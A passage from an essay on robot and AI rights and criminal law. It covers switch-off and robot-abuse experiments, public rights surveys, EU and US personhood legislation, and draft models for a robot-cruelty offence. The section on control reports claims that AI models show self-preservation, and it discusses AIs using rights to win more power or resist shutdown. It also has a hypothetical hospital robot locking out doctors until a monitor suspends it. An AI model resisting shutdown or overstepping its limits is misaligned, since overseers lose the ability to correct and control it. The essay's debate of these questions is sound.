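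At the end, a voice over a loudspeaker told the participants that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For half of each group, Nao then cried out "Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared.

Of the 43 people who heard Nao protest, 13 left it on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't hear it. Nao's earlier friendliness made no significant difference to the decision, but only 14 people left it on, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Among those who switched it off, people who had met the businesslike Nao hesitated longest when it protested, for about 14 seconds on average compared with 6 for the friendly one. Horstmann and colleagues think the sudden emotion clashed with the impression these people had formed. The times in this group varied widely, so a few very long waits may also have raised the average.

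Horstmann and colleagues measured what people did when asked to switch off a robot, Nao, that protested. Some of those who spared it said that switching it off was against its will or that they felt sorry for it. Others were curious about what it would do next, or worried about pressing the wrong button. The researchers treat the protest as a sign of autonomy, but it also expressed fear. In the conjoint experiment, expressing emotions had about twice the effect of behaving autonomously, so Nao's fear may have mattered more than its apparent will. A robot that calmly declined to be switched off would be a useful comparison.

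Seventy per cent of the people who heard the plea switched Nao off anyway. They may have thought that switching off a robot does it no lasting harm. But in an earlier experiment described by Horstmann and colleagues, people also obeyed when an experimenter told them to give a robot electric shocks for its mistakes. The experiment was modelled on Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience. Every participant went up to the maximum of 450 volts, although they felt uneasy and showed the robot some compassion. In Milgram's comparable experiment, where participants believed they were shocking a human, 40% went that far.

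A hidden human controlled the robot in both the Robovie and the Nao experiments. This made the sessions nearly identical for all participants, but it also meant they were responding to a robot that behaved more intelligently than any robot researchers could build at the time.

### A robot that fights back

To compare a robot with a human victim, researchers would ideally show people exactly the same abuse of each. Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, did this using a 2019 spoof video by the film company Corridor Digital, in which engineers torment Atlas, a humanoid robot made by Boston Dynamics. A human actor had performed the movements of the computer-generated robot, and the company gave the researchers both the finished video and the footage of the actor.

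Some participants watched 14 clips of the human being abused, and others watched the robot being abused, with acts ranging from insults to kicks and gunfire. After each clip they rated how acceptable the behaviour was, on a scale from 1 ("forbidden") to 7 ("required"). Two more clips then showed the victim fighting back. The researchers excluded 39 people who had seen the video before or found it unrealistic, which left 127 English speakers recruited online.

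Participants rated abuse of the human at 2.40 on average and abuse of the robot at 2.53, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both ratings fall between "unacceptable" and "frowned upon". But participants rated the human's retaliation as more acceptable (3.74) than the robot's identical retaliation (2.99). Further analysis suggested that this was because they saw the robot's blows as more abusive.

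The equal scores for moral judgement may not mean that participants thought the two acts equally wrong, because each participant rated only one clip. Someone who called shooting the robot "unacceptable" may have used the word as he would for shooting at a parked car, while someone who saw the actor may have been thinking of murder. If each participant had rated both clips, the scores might have been much further apart.

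Bartneck and Keijsers think that participants judged abuse of the human and the robot alike because they saw the robot as human-like. They reject another explanation, that participants condemned the bullies' characters whoever the victim was, because participants did distinguish between human and robot when the victim fought back. I think that distinction more naturally supports the explanation they reject.

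Participants were less ready to excuse self-defense by the robot than by the human, which suggests they did not see the robot as a victim in the same sense. A person can despise someone for kicking a machine and still think the machine has nothing to defend.

Bartneck and Keijsers offer other explanations for why people judged the robot more harshly. People may expect robots to be more rational than humans and so forgive them less for lashing out. Films have also taught audiences to fear robots that turn on their makers. Either explanation would fit Ladak and colleagues' suggestion that people care about AIs only if they are harmless. Assault law protects people even if they are frightening, so protection that depended on good behaviour would fall well short of the rights humans grant one another.

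The participants saw all this on a screen. According to Bartneck and Keijsers, some studies found that people respond more strongly to a robot in the room than to one on a screen, while others found no difference. In one of Keijsers' experiments, people punished a physical robot less severely than a virtual copy.

### Which rights people would grant

Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, asked 1,270 American internet users to rate statements about 11 rights that future robots or AI programs might have, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Participants then read a few information cards about legal personhood, which took them a little over a minute and a half on average, and answered again.

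| Right | Average before the cards | Average after the cards |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from cruel treatment and punishment | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Freedom of speech | −0.39 | −0.18 |
| Copyright | −0.39 | −0.25 |
| Privacy | −0.58 | −0.41 |
| Free choice of occupation | −0.74 | −0.54 |
| Payment for work | −0.80 | −0.51 |
| Nationality | −0.81 | −0.51 |
| Suing and being sued | −0.83 | −0.55 |
| Entering contracts | −0.86 | −0.57 |
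| Life | −0.96 | −0.67 |
| Holding assets | −0.98 | −0.66 |

Protection from cruelty was the only right with an average above zero, both before and after the cards, but an average of 0.17 is much closer to "neither agree nor disagree" than to "somewhat agree". In a smaller survey of 164 people, chosen to match the American population by age, gender and region, the rights came out in much the same order.

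The right to life ranked near the bottom, even though one version of the statement said only that no one should be able to turn off or kill robots. Most people apparently see nothing wrong with turning off or killing a robot as long as nobody is cruel to it, much as many people accept the killing of farm animals but object to cruelty towards them.

The cards made people somewhat more favourable to the other ten rights. The most effective set gave examples of non-humans that already have legal rights, such as companies and the Whanganui River in New Zealand. This suggests that some people had opposed the rights because they believed only humans can have them. But Lima and colleagues admit that most of the cards supported granting rights, and nobody read the case against. When asked the same questions again, participants may also have guessed what the researchers were hoping for, though Lima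 and colleagues doubt this had much effect.

People were noticeably less willing to protect robots from cruelty when the statement said that robots should have a "right" to this protection. Lima and colleagues suggest that the less direct wording, without the word "right", sounds like a new duty for humans instead of a new entitlement for machines. Criminal offences are normally worded as duties, so a ban on cruelty to robots might be more popular than a robot's right not to suffer it, even if the same people would be punished under either.

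The survey comes closer than the other studies to measuring support for law, but it didn't mention police, fines or prison. Someone can agree that people shouldn't be cruel to robots without wanting cruelty punished, just as they might agree that people shouldn't be rude to waiters. The survey also didn't ask whether the protection would be for the robot's sake, so support for the one popular right is compatible with every argument for protecting robots indirectly.

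### How human are today's robots?

Hörnle's prediction applies as long as robots remain different from humans, and some of the differences are shrinking faster than others. Conversation has changed the most since the experiments with Robovie and Nao. Those robots needed a hidden operator, but a language model can now improvise a robot's jokes, small talk and protests. In short text conversations, people often can't tell a good language model from a human, although a robot also has to hear well in a noisy room and answer without an awkward pause.

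Walking has improved too. In November 2025 the Chinese carmaker XPeng showed a humanoid, IRON, that walked so realistically that many viewers suspected a person was inside. The company cut open the covering of its leg on camera to prove otherwise. Robot hands are further behind. When 1X began taking orders for its household humanoid NEO in October 2025, it planned to have human operators remotely guide the robot through chores it hadn't learned.

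Ameca, a robot made by the British company Engineered Arts, can frown, smile and look surprised quite convincingly, but it cannot walk. Unitree's G1 walks and runs but has a smooth visor instead of a face. No robot yet seems to combine the most human-like gait, face and conversation, and even one that did would not meet Hörnle's requirement that it resemble humans in "all or most" psychological respects.

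Robots remain different from us and still lack human rights, as she predicted. This is only weak evidence that the differences she lists are the reason, because we would see the same result if people refused robots rights in the belief that robots feel nothing. People who believe this might keep refusing even after all the visible differences had disappeared.

### Campaigners for chatbots

Chatbots are a harder case for her, because they have no bodies and some people already campaign for them. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, claimed that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient and that he had found it a lawyer at its request. A small group called the United Foundation of AI Rights now campaigns for the interests of AI systems. Ladak and colleagues also cite a study of Replika, a companion chatbot, in which users felt guilty about causing its "death" by deleting the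 app, or about giving it too little emotional support.

People have demanded rights for machines without human-like bodies, and survey evidence also suggests that such a body isn't necessary. Lima and colleagues found no overall difference between support for rights for robots and for AI programs. In the conjoint experiment, a human-like body added 15.9 points, but an AI with no body could more than make up the difference by expressing emotions.

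Still, Hörnle predicted that there would be no *widespread* demands for equal treatment, and a few campaigners don't contradict that. When OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o in August 2025, many users protested, and the company quickly restored it for paying customers. But most of the protesters wanted their companion back, which is closer to Inga's complaint about Otto than to a demand made on the chatbot's behalf.

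Chatbots also don't show that intelligence alone is enough to make people grant protection, since they are talkative, attentive and good at sounding moved. Chess programs are a better test. They have played better than any human for decades, and hardly anyone has asked for them to have rights. The evidence therefore favours Hörnle on intelligence, emotional expression and social competence more than on bodies. A body may matter in a more practical way for criminal law, because nobody can physically attack a chatbot in public.

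### Sympathy by design

All these findings concern what makes people care about a robot, not what would make it a victim. Nao's plea was two or three sentences scripted by the researchers. Adding it raised the share of people who spared the robot from 2% to 30%, but did not affect whether Nao had interests that could be harmed.

To protect robots, Yang and colleagues recommend human-like features for those that work where abuse is likely, such as public places and schools. Ladak and colleagues are more cautious. They note that such features might reduce abuse, but that other research has linked human-likeness to more abuse, and that users may be distressed by obligations they wrongly think they have to a machine. They cite a proposal by the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza that designers should make AI systems evoke reactions that match their true moral status. Designers would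 then not make a robot whimper if it feels nothing, but would give a robot that could suffer a way to make people notice.

That is a good rule for an honest designer who knows which kind of robot he has built. But at present nobody can be sure which kind they have built, and companies have other reasons for choosing how their robots behave. A company that wants to spend less on broken delivery robots could make them cry out when someone kicks them. A company whose customers feel guilty about switching off their household robots at night could train the robots never to object.

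## Are lawmakers moving towards rights for robots or away from them?

No legislature seems to have made it a crime to be cruel to a robot, and very few have discussed doing so. Lawmakers have argued instead about whether robots and other AI systems should be legal persons. Many worried about who would pay when a machine hurt someone, which led some to propose personhood and others to ban it.

### Electronic persons in Europe

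On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robots, by 396 votes to 123. It asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to study several ways of compensating people injured by robots, but didn't create any law itself. Most of the options in paragraph 59 were fairly ordinary, such as compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, and a register linking each robot to its fund.

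In point (f) of that paragraph, Parliament made the unusual suggestion that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might, in the long run, become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Suppose a delivery robot that has learned its own route knocks over a cyclist. The manufacturer blames what the robot learned after the sale, and the owner says he did nothing wrong. If the robot were an electronic person, the cyclist could claim from the robot itself, which would pay with money that humans had set aside for it. But nothing in point (f) would protect the robot if someone attacked it.

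The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's institutions, opposed legal personhood for robots in May 2017 because of moral hazard, since manufacturers would have less reason to build robots carefully if the robots themselves could be held liable. In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics published an open letter against the idea. They argued that if robots were persons in the way humans are, they would hold human rights, including rights to dignity and integrity, which would conflict with the rights of humans. They also argued that giving robots the kind of personhood companies have would require humans behind the robots to direct them.

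The argument about dignity doesn't really apply to point (f), which was about paying for damage. Moral hazard is a better objection. If the cyclist's injuries cost €500,000 and the robot's fund held €50,000, he would have to find someone else to pay the rest. Another option in paragraph 59 would have limited the liability of manufacturers and owners who paid into a fund.

The Commission never proposed electronic personhood. In October 2020 Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality, because the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. In 2024 the EU revised its product liability rules to cover software, which should make it easier for the cyclist to claim compensation from the manufacturer.

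Saudi Arabia seemed to go further than Europe. In October 2017, the organisers of an investment conference in Riyadh announced that the humanoid robot Sophia had become a Saudi citizen. No published decree, passport or court decision appears to have given this legal effect. Critics noted that Sophia was on stage without a headscarf or a male guardian, which Saudi women could not easily have done. If someone smashed Sophia, the obvious injured party would still be Hanson Robotics, the Hong Kong company that built it.

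### The American bans

American states have moved in the opposite direction. According to AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), legislators in 12 states have introduced bills since 2022 to deny AI systems legal personhood, consciousness or both. By September 2026 four states had passed a ban on AI personhood. These are the four, along with some of the proposals that had not become law by then:

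| State | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | House Bill 720 | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Ban on AI personhood | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Ban on AI personhood | Law since 2024 |
| Tennessee | Ban on AI personhood | Law by September 2026 |
| Oklahoma | House Bill 3546 | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026 |
| Ohio | House Bill 469 | Introduced in 2025 |
| Missouri | AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act | Introduced |
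| Kentucky | Proposal by Representative Adrielle Camuel | Announced in September 2026 |

Idaho's law provides that "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". The legislature mostly wanted to stop "rights of nature" campaigners from winning legal standing for rivers and other natural features. In Washington State, voters in the city of Everett gave the Snohomish River legal rights in November 2024. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) describes how a state representative responded with a bill to deny legal status to AI, atmospheric gases, astronomical objects and the weather, a list he had copied from Utah's law.

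Newer bills focus on AI, and some also deny that it has a mind. Under Ohio's bill, AI systems could not be "considered to possess consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings". Missouri's would declare them "non-sentient entities" for all purposes of state law. The Ohio bill would cover robots as well as chatbots, because its definition of AI, quoted in *Ohio House Bill 469*, begins with "any software, machine, or system capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions".

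Sponsors in three states want to stop people from avoiding liability by blaming AI. Cody Maynard, the Republican who wrote the Oklahoma bill, said that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would". In Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, he explains that he wants to stop the makers of self-driving cars from blaming the AI for a crash. He also mentions people who try to marry AI companions, and children who harmed themselves after talking to chatbots. Thaddeus Claggett, the Republican behind Ohio's bill, wants to block the defence "it wasn't me, the AI did it", according to *What is a person?*. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports that the bill from Camuel, a Democrat, would also prevent people from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

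Claggett also has a religious reason. He believes that only humans are made in the image of God and that AI will "forever and always be non-sentient". He told reporters that a donkey's ability to speak would not make it human.

A ban on personhood does little to address the reasonable worry about blame. A car company already can't escape liability by blaming the car, because the car is not a person, and a ban would keep it that way. But the victim of a crash may still have to prove that a human or company was at fault. AI Frontiers points out that this could be hard if an autonomous system did something nobody intended. Making the company pay regardless of fault would help the victim much more than declaring that the car is not a person.

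### What a ban leaves open

Idaho's law denies personhood to AI and animals in the same sentence, yet Idaho also punishes cruelty to animals. As Alexander and Simon note in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), many states protect animals as sentient beings without treating them as persons. The Idaho legislature could therefore make cruelty to robots a crime without amending its ban on AI personhood.

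A declaration that AI can't be conscious would be a much bigger obstacle. If Ohio passed Claggett's bill and later made it a crime to cause a robot to suffer, a defendant could argue that under Ohio law no robot can suffer. The legislature would have to make an exception or base the offence on something else, such as distress to witnesses.

Claggett's reasons don't support this part of his bill. His donkey isn't human and presumably isn't made in God's image, but it can feel pain, and Ohio law protects it from cruelty. If he is right about what makes humans special, that may show that robots shouldn't be persons, but it doesn't show that they can't suffer.

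According to AI Frontiers, the bans mainly stop judges from recognising AI systems as persons, which they might otherwise do by analogy with existing cases. This matters less in criminal law, because judges in most American states can't create new crimes. A ban makes it harder to persuade a court that "person" in an assault statute includes a robot, but that argument was already weak.

The Regulatory Review objects that these laws close the question "permanently", since none of them expires or requires lawmakers to look at new evidence. That overstates the problem, because a legislature can repeal its own statutes, but legislatures often leave old laws alone, and an expiry date would force them to reconsider. The Regulatory Review suggests that the laws expire after ten years, or that lawmakers have to review them if a body such as the National Academies, which advise the US government on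 science, finds that the evidence has changed. Either change would let Maynard keep his ban for now.

Utah's law may not survive in its present form. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which brings lawsuits on behalf of animals, has challenged it, arguing that the legislature took over a decision that belongs to the courts. The case was still pending in June 2026.

### Companies without people

Some politicians want to give machines legal powers. In May 2026 Javier Milei, the president of Argentina, sent Congress a bill to create a "non-human corporation". According to Daily Maverick's *The vexed spectre of awarding legal personhood to AI* (2026), AI agents or robots could own and run such a company without human shareholders. The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied that prison deters human executives but would not deter a machine. Milei answered that legal personhood would make machines easier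 to govern, because the authorities could fine them, seize their assets or dissolve them.

Lopušek's Slovak blog post *Sme pripravení na nové virtuálne entity v našich životoch?* reports that an automated company would still need a human administrator, so the text may be more modest than the publicity suggests.

Milei's proposal could nevertheless give a robot unusual protection. If a non-human corporation owned the robot that ran it, anyone who smashed the robot would damage the company's property. The robot might then be able to file a complaint for the company, at least if its software survived, and unlike hitchBOT's owners, it might well choose to. But the law would still be protecting the company's property, and the state could dissolve the company whenever it had legal grounds to, regardless of the effect on the robot.

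### Would rights mean losing control?

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, thinks giving AI systems rights would be a huge mistake. In The Hans India's *AI Rights Debate*, he warns that this "would mean we're not allowed to shut them down". He adds that some AI models already show signs of self-preservation in experiments.

Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, make a more detailed case against personhood. Erik Hoel works at Bicameral Labs, a research nonprofit, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on powerful AI. They argue roughly as follows:

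1. A being deserves the rights of a human person only if it has a unified consciousness that lasts over time, with experiences that feel good or bad.
2. Today's artificial neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, because of how they are built.
3. Even if they were conscious, the experiences wouldn't belong to one lasting individual, since a leading AI system now works more like a swarm.
4. So these systems have no claim to the kind of personhood that humans have.
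5. Giving them the kind that companies have would be dangerous. People sympathise with machines more easily than with companies, and machines can argue for themselves, so some of them would use any rights they got to win more.
6. Developers can also copy an AI system, so AI systems with a right to vote would soon outnumber human voters.
7. So humans should keep control of AI systems and give them almost no rights.

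Step 3 fits chatbots better than it fits some robots. A company can run thousands of copies of a chatbot at once, and it is hard to say which of them would be the person. Alexander and Simon suggest that it may be easier to identify a lasting individual in a robot if its own hardware contains its long-term memory, does all of its thinking and no other system's, and can't be backed up. (Bryson's advice to back up every robot would therefore also make robots less like persons.)

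Hoel and Aguirre also recommend building AI with as little capacity for consciousness as possible. In *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026), Hoel calls such systems "qualiaphobic", from "qualia", a philosophical term for the felt qualities of experience. If engineers could build such systems reliably, nobody would need to worry about denying them rights. But engineers would need an accepted theory of consciousness to know which designs qualify.

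Alexander and Simon, a lawyer and a philosopher, reply to Bengio and others who think rights would rule out an off-switch. They ask what American law should do if someone builds an AI system that would deserve rights. They don't argue that anyone should build one, or propose rights for today's systems.

1. Suppose the law recognises an AI system as a person, because it can reason, govern itself, keep promises and remain the same individual over time, and perhaps because it is conscious.
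2. It would then plausibly have a right to go on existing, much as humans have a right to life.
3. Switching it off doesn't end its existence if someone saves its current state and its weights, which are the numbers that encode what it has learned. It only restricts its liberty.
4. The law already allows the state to restrict people's liberty for the safety of others, for example by quarantine, so long as it follows a fair procedure and goes no further than it needs to.
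5. In almost every dangerous situation, suspending the system would be enough to protect people.
6. So the law could require every AI person to have an off-switch, although permanent deletion would be about as hard to justify as the death penalty.

Under the proposal, if a hospital robot that the law counts as a person started planning to lock the doctors out of the building, a monitoring system that is not itself a person would suspend the robot immediately. A board of humans and AI persons would then decide whether to switch it back on. Because the robot would be unconscious, an agent it had chosen earlier would represent it. The board would have to review the case periodically, and the government might have to justify any further suspension, since an endless one would amount to deletion.

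Alexander and Simon also argue that such a system could be safer than one without rights, because an AI that expects to be switched back on has less reason to resist being switched off than one that expects deletion. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that rights for AI could reduce the risk of violent conflict, and that existing law will increase it. Nobody knows whether a real AI system would trust such a promise.

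The two sides agree that today's systems shouldn't be persons, but they disagree about how rights would affect human control. In *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (2026), Hoel writes that rights inherently mean a loss of control, because their purpose is freedom from control. Alexander and Simon see rights as claims that courts routinely limit. A patient in quarantine, for example, has rights but still can't leave.

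This seems right as an answer to Bengio, since having rights doesn't exempt anyone from the law. It is less convincing as an answer to Hoel and Aguirre, who worry about who would control the law once AI persons had money and votes. The proposed review board would itself give AI persons a say in whether other AI persons stay switched off.

They also disagree about companies. Alexander and Simon think that company-style personhood creates no special problem with off-switches, because governments can dissolve the companies they create. Hoel and Aguirre consider a company run by a machine one of the most dangerous possibilities. Over several centuries, companies have gained many of the rights of persons, including the right to spend money to influence elections in the United States, and a machine in charge of a company could use them all. Delaware is already exploring a business entity that an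 AI agent would run. If such a company had funded politicians' campaigns, those politicians might be unwilling to dissolve it.

Most of the dangers that Hoel and Aguirre describe wouldn't follow from a ban on cruelty to robots. They distinguish between powers, such as voting and owning property, and protections, such as the one against torture. An offence of cruelty would protect a robot without giving it any of these powers, and a human prosecutor could bring the case. Hoel and Aguirre could reply that the robot would cite the law as proof that it matters, and ask for more. Laws against cruelty to dogs have never led to voting rights for dogs, but dogs can't ask for them. A robot's ability to ask is a reason for lawmakers to be careful about what they grant next, but a weak reason to leave it unprotected if there is good evidence that it can suffer.

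### What voters want

American voters mostly agree with the legislators who want bans. The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) reports a survey of 2,585 people by Noble Predictive Insights in early June. Among registered voters, 77% thought AI should always be treated as a tool controlled by humans, 11% thought advanced systems should "eventually be eligible for legal rights and personhood", and 12% weren't sure. Support for rights was 11% among both Republicans and Democrats, but higher among people aged 18 to 29 (21%) and Black respondents (24%).

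The question combined legal rights with personhood, and the only alternative it offered was that AI should always be a tool. Someone who thought robots should have roughly the legal status of dogs had no good answer to choose. The poll is therefore decent evidence that voters don't want AI to have the legal status of a person, but it provides little evidence about whether they would support a law against cruelty. When Lima and colleagues asked about rights separately in 2020, protection from cruelty was the only one that people on average supported, and only slightly.

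An academic survey that asked about *sentient* AI got a very different result. In 2023, the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, surveyed a nationally representative sample of American adults, and 38% supported legal rights for such systems. The two surveys are three years apart and used different questions, so the gap doesn't show that support has fallen. Many people may oppose rights for AI as they imagine it now but support some rights for a machine that could feel. In the 2023 survey, 69% also wanted to ban the development of sentient AI, which would prevent the question of its rights from arising.

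## What would an offence that protects robots have to say?

Anyone who wanted to make cruelty to robots a crime would have to start from existing offences. There are four obvious models: criminal damage, a ban on public violence, an anti-cruelty offence that protects robots for the good of society, and an offence with the robot itself as the victim. Whichever model a legislature chose, it would have to decide what the law protects, what it forbids, what the offender must have intended or known, what would excuse them, and who can start a prosecution.

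### Four models

Criminal damage protects the owner's property. It forbids intentional or reckless damage to a robot that belongs to someone else, and in England the maximum sentence is ten years in prison. The damage needn't be permanent. According to Lawtons' *What is criminal damage?*, a law firm's guide, damage counts if it affects the property's value or performance, so breaking a robot's knee qualifies even if a mechanic can quickly fix it. Under the *Criminal Damage Act 1971*, a defendant has a lawful excuse if he honestly believed that the owner had agreed to the damage, or would have agreed had the owner known the circumstances, even if that belief was unreasonable. Anyone can report the damage to the police, but a report is unlikely to lead to a conviction if the owner doesn't mind.

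In *Should violence against robots be banned?*, Mamak proposes banning intentional violence against life-like robots in public places to protect people who would witness it. The only exemption is for artistic performances, though a court would presumably also apply general defences such as necessity. The ban would apply even if the robot's owner gave permission, and a police officer who saw the attack could start a case. It covers only live violence in physical places, so it would not stop someone from showing a film of the same attack on a big screen in a public square. Mamak's later book, *Robotics, AI and Criminal Law* (2024), makes a wider case for protecting robots beyond their value as property, again based on how people experience them.

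*The Almost People* (Ozturk, 2022), a doctoral thesis that compares German, Italian and Irish law, proposes an anti-cruelty offence that would extend animal protection offences to robots that express pain in human-like ways, whoever owns them. The offence would protect society's sensitivity to violence, since Ozturk holds that robots have no interests of their own. Ozturk concedes, however, that no research decisively shows that unpunished attacks on robots make people less sensitive to attacks on humans.

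The offence would need wording such as "whoever, without a legitimate purpose, violently treats a robot that reacts as a person or animal in pain would react". The offender would have to know, or have good reason to know, that the robot would react that way. Adding the word "robot" to an animal cruelty statute wouldn't be enough, because those statutes generally require the animal to suffer. Any member of the public could report the offender, as they can report a neighbour who mistreats a dog.

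An offence with the robot as victim would protect the robot's own interest in not suffering. Most of the wording could come from the *Animal Welfare Act 2006*. The Act forbids causing an animal unnecessary suffering, applies to owners as well as strangers, and punishes an owner who fails to take reasonable steps to stop someone else from doing so. If Parliament extended the Act to listed kinds of robot, a father who let his son burn the household robot with an iron would be guilty along with the son. Local authorities can prosecute under the Act, so an owner could not block a case.

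The Animal Welfare Act 2006 applies to someone who "knew, or ought reasonably to have known" that the animal would suffer. Explanatory notes from Defra, the environment department, confirm that the prosecution doesn't have to prove actual knowledge. This rule would matter even more for robots, since nearly every defendant could sincerely say he thought the robot felt nothing.

### Five acts

The table shows how the four models would treat five acts. In the last column, "listed" means that parliament has accepted evidence that this kind of robot can suffer, and no robot today would qualify.

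| Act | Criminal damage | Public-violence ban | Anti-cruelty offence | Robot as victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger smashes a delivery robot | Offence | No offence, unless the robot is life-like | No offence, unless the robot reacts as if in pain | Offence only if listed |
| An owner beats his own pleading humanoid in the street | No offence | Offence | Offence | Offence only if listed |
| He does the same at home | No offence | No offence | Offence | Offence only if listed |
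| An engineer shoves a robot to test its balance | No offence, if the owner agrees | No offence in a laboratory, but possibly one in the street | No offence | No offence, unless the robot is listed and the test causes needless suffering |
| A passer-by wrecks a robot to reach a trapped child | No offence | No offence | No offence | No offence |

A typical delivery robot looks like a cool box on wheels and doesn't plead, so only criminal damage reliably covers an attack on it. A legislature would still need that offence, whatever new one it created.

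Unlike the public-violence ban, the anti-cruelty offence also applies inside the owner's home. Its justification is weaker there, because a beating that nobody hears about can hardly dull society's sensitivity to violence.

The anti-cruelty offence and the offence with the robot as victim can both apply to the same beating, but each also covers cases the other doesn't. Suppose an owner turns off his robot's voice and flinching before he beats it. The anti-cruelty offence doesn't apply, because the robot no longer reacts as if in pain. If the robot can suffer, though, the beating is just as painful, and the owner is still guilty of an offence against the robot. If he beats a humanoid that pleads but isn't listed, only the anti-cruelty offence applies.

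An engineer who shoves a robot to test it commits no criminal damage if his employer wants him to do it. His purpose means he doesn't commit the anti-cruelty offence either. If the robot could suffer, a court would also ask whether he could have learned the same thing by hurting it less. Mamak's ban on public violence could apply to him if he ran the test in a car park, because Mamak exempts art but doesn't mention engineering.

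### Which robots?

Mamak's appearance test would give a plastic figure with a motion sensor and one motor to wave its arm the same protection as a humanoid that holds conversations. This is defensible if the ban is meant to protect people who witness the abuse, since beating either one may look just as bad. But if the offence treats the robot as the victim, the test would lead to convictions for hurting an object that can't be hurt.

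If the offence defined protected robots by an inner capacity, such as the ability to suffer, neither a man kicking a robot nor the constable who finds him could check whether the robot had it. Animal law avoids this problem by listing the kinds of animal it protects, so a constable only has to recognise a dog. Defra explains that the Animal Welfare Act 2006 covers only vertebrates because they were "currently the only demonstrably sentient animals".

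A list would be harder to use for robots. Any two dogs have much the same nervous system, but two robots with identical bodies may run different software, and an update could move one of them on or off the list. The list would therefore have to name software versions as well as models, and listed robots would need a visible mark. Someone who attacked a marked robot could hardly claim he had no reason to know it was protected. But manufacturers might resist the mark if customers would pay less for a machine they couldn't treat as they liked.

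### Injury and death with a backup

Criminal damage doesn't normally cover wiping a robot's memory, because under the 1971 Act, changing the contents of a computer isn't damage unless it impairs the computer's physical condition. (England has a separate law against unauthorised tampering with computers, but it doesn't stop an owner from wiping his own.)

If a robot can suffer, its injuries are fairly easy to identify. A person's broken arm is an injury even if it heals, and replacing a robot's arm doesn't undo the pain of losing it. Restoring the robot from a backup might erase its memory of a beating, but the beating still injured it, just as a man who drugs his victim so that she remembers nothing has still attacked her.

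It is harder to say what would kill a robot. In *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human*, Mamak (2021) asks whether a robot is "dead" if its body is gone but all its data are safe online. He notes that the test for human death has changed from the loss of heart and lung function to brain death. For his own argument, he counts a robot as dead only if it is completely destroyed.

Suppose a man crushes a robot that was last backed up at midnight. If the manufacturer loads the backup into a new body, the robot loses only its memories since midnight, rather like someone who can't remember the hours before a car crash. If the manufacturer decides a new body is too expensive, the robot never runs again, although the man did the same thing. Homicide law already accepts this apparent unfairness, since a good surgeon can turn what would have been a murder into an attempted murder. The bigger problem is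 that a backup could sit on a server for thirty years before anyone restored it. English law used to treat a death as murder only if the victim died within a year and a day of the injury. Parliament abolished that rule in 1996, but a legislature could adopt a similar one and count a robot as dead if nobody had restored it by a fixed date.

Copies that run at the same time raise another difficulty. If two copies of a robot have worked in different homes for a month, each has a month of memories that the other lacks. Someone who destroys one copy and its backups therefore can't use the other's survival as a defence. The court should ask whether anyone can restore the destroyed robot's memories.

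A legislature could avoid most of these puzzles by leaving killing out of the offence. *Analysing the Arguments For* (2015), an article in a British animal law journal, observes that animal protection legislation has never explicitly made it an offence to kill a non-wild animal. The 2006 Act exempts killing "in an appropriate and humane manner", and Mamak gives the example of a farmer who may slaughter an animal but can be punished for cruelty to it. Applying the same rule to a robot with an inner life like a cow's would be consistent, but the rule would be much harder to defend for a robot that had plans for its future.

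### Testing, resetting and scrapping

Owners test, sell, wipe and scrap robots. If the law made no exceptions, owning a listed robot would be nearly impossible. But an exception for anything an owner normally does would be far too wide, as was North Carolina's exemption for the deaths of enslaved people under "moderate correction".

The 2006 Act offers a better approach because its exceptions depend mostly on why and how a person acts. The court considers whether the defendant had a legitimate purpose, whether he could have avoided or reduced the suffering, whether the suffering was proportionate to the purpose, and whether he acted as a reasonably competent and humane person would. An engineer who shoves a robot ten times to record how it recovers should be exempt, but not an owner who has been drinking and claims he was checking its balance. A separate Act of 1986 covers most animal research,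 and a parliament could also regulate robotics laboratories under their own law.

The offence could also allow owners to scrap robots humanely, which would presumably mean switching a robot off before crushing it. That would take the owner a few seconds. Selling a robot needs no exception, because an offence of cruelty doesn't forbid it.

Resetting is the hardest case, because it may cause no pain and an offence based on suffering might not cover it. The 2006 Act has a separate offence of mutilation, which bans procedures that interfere with an animal's sensitive tissues or bones unless they are for its medical treatment or ministers have exempted them. A legislature could similarly ban wiping a listed robot's memory except to repair it. But that would make resale difficult, because families won't want to sell a robot that still holds their private memories. Ministers might therefore have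 to exempt the removal of private memories. That exemption could let an owner erase most of the memory of a robot that had spent ten years with one family.

A parliament that simply added robots to the 2006 Act could also ban robot fighting contests by accident. The Act makes it a crime to arrange an animal fight, to bet on one, or to watch one without a reasonable excuse. In May 2025, humanoid robots made by Unitree fought in a kick-boxing tournament before an audience in Hangzhou, China. If the robots felt nothing, there would be no reason to prosecute the spectators.

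### A child behind the robot

All four models excuse the passer-by who wrecks a robot to reach a trapped child, although criminal damage does so indirectly. The 1971 Act specifically excuses damaging property to protect other property, but not to protect a person. The passer-by would have to say that he believed the owner would have agreed, or rely on the general defence of necessity, which the Act leaves in place.

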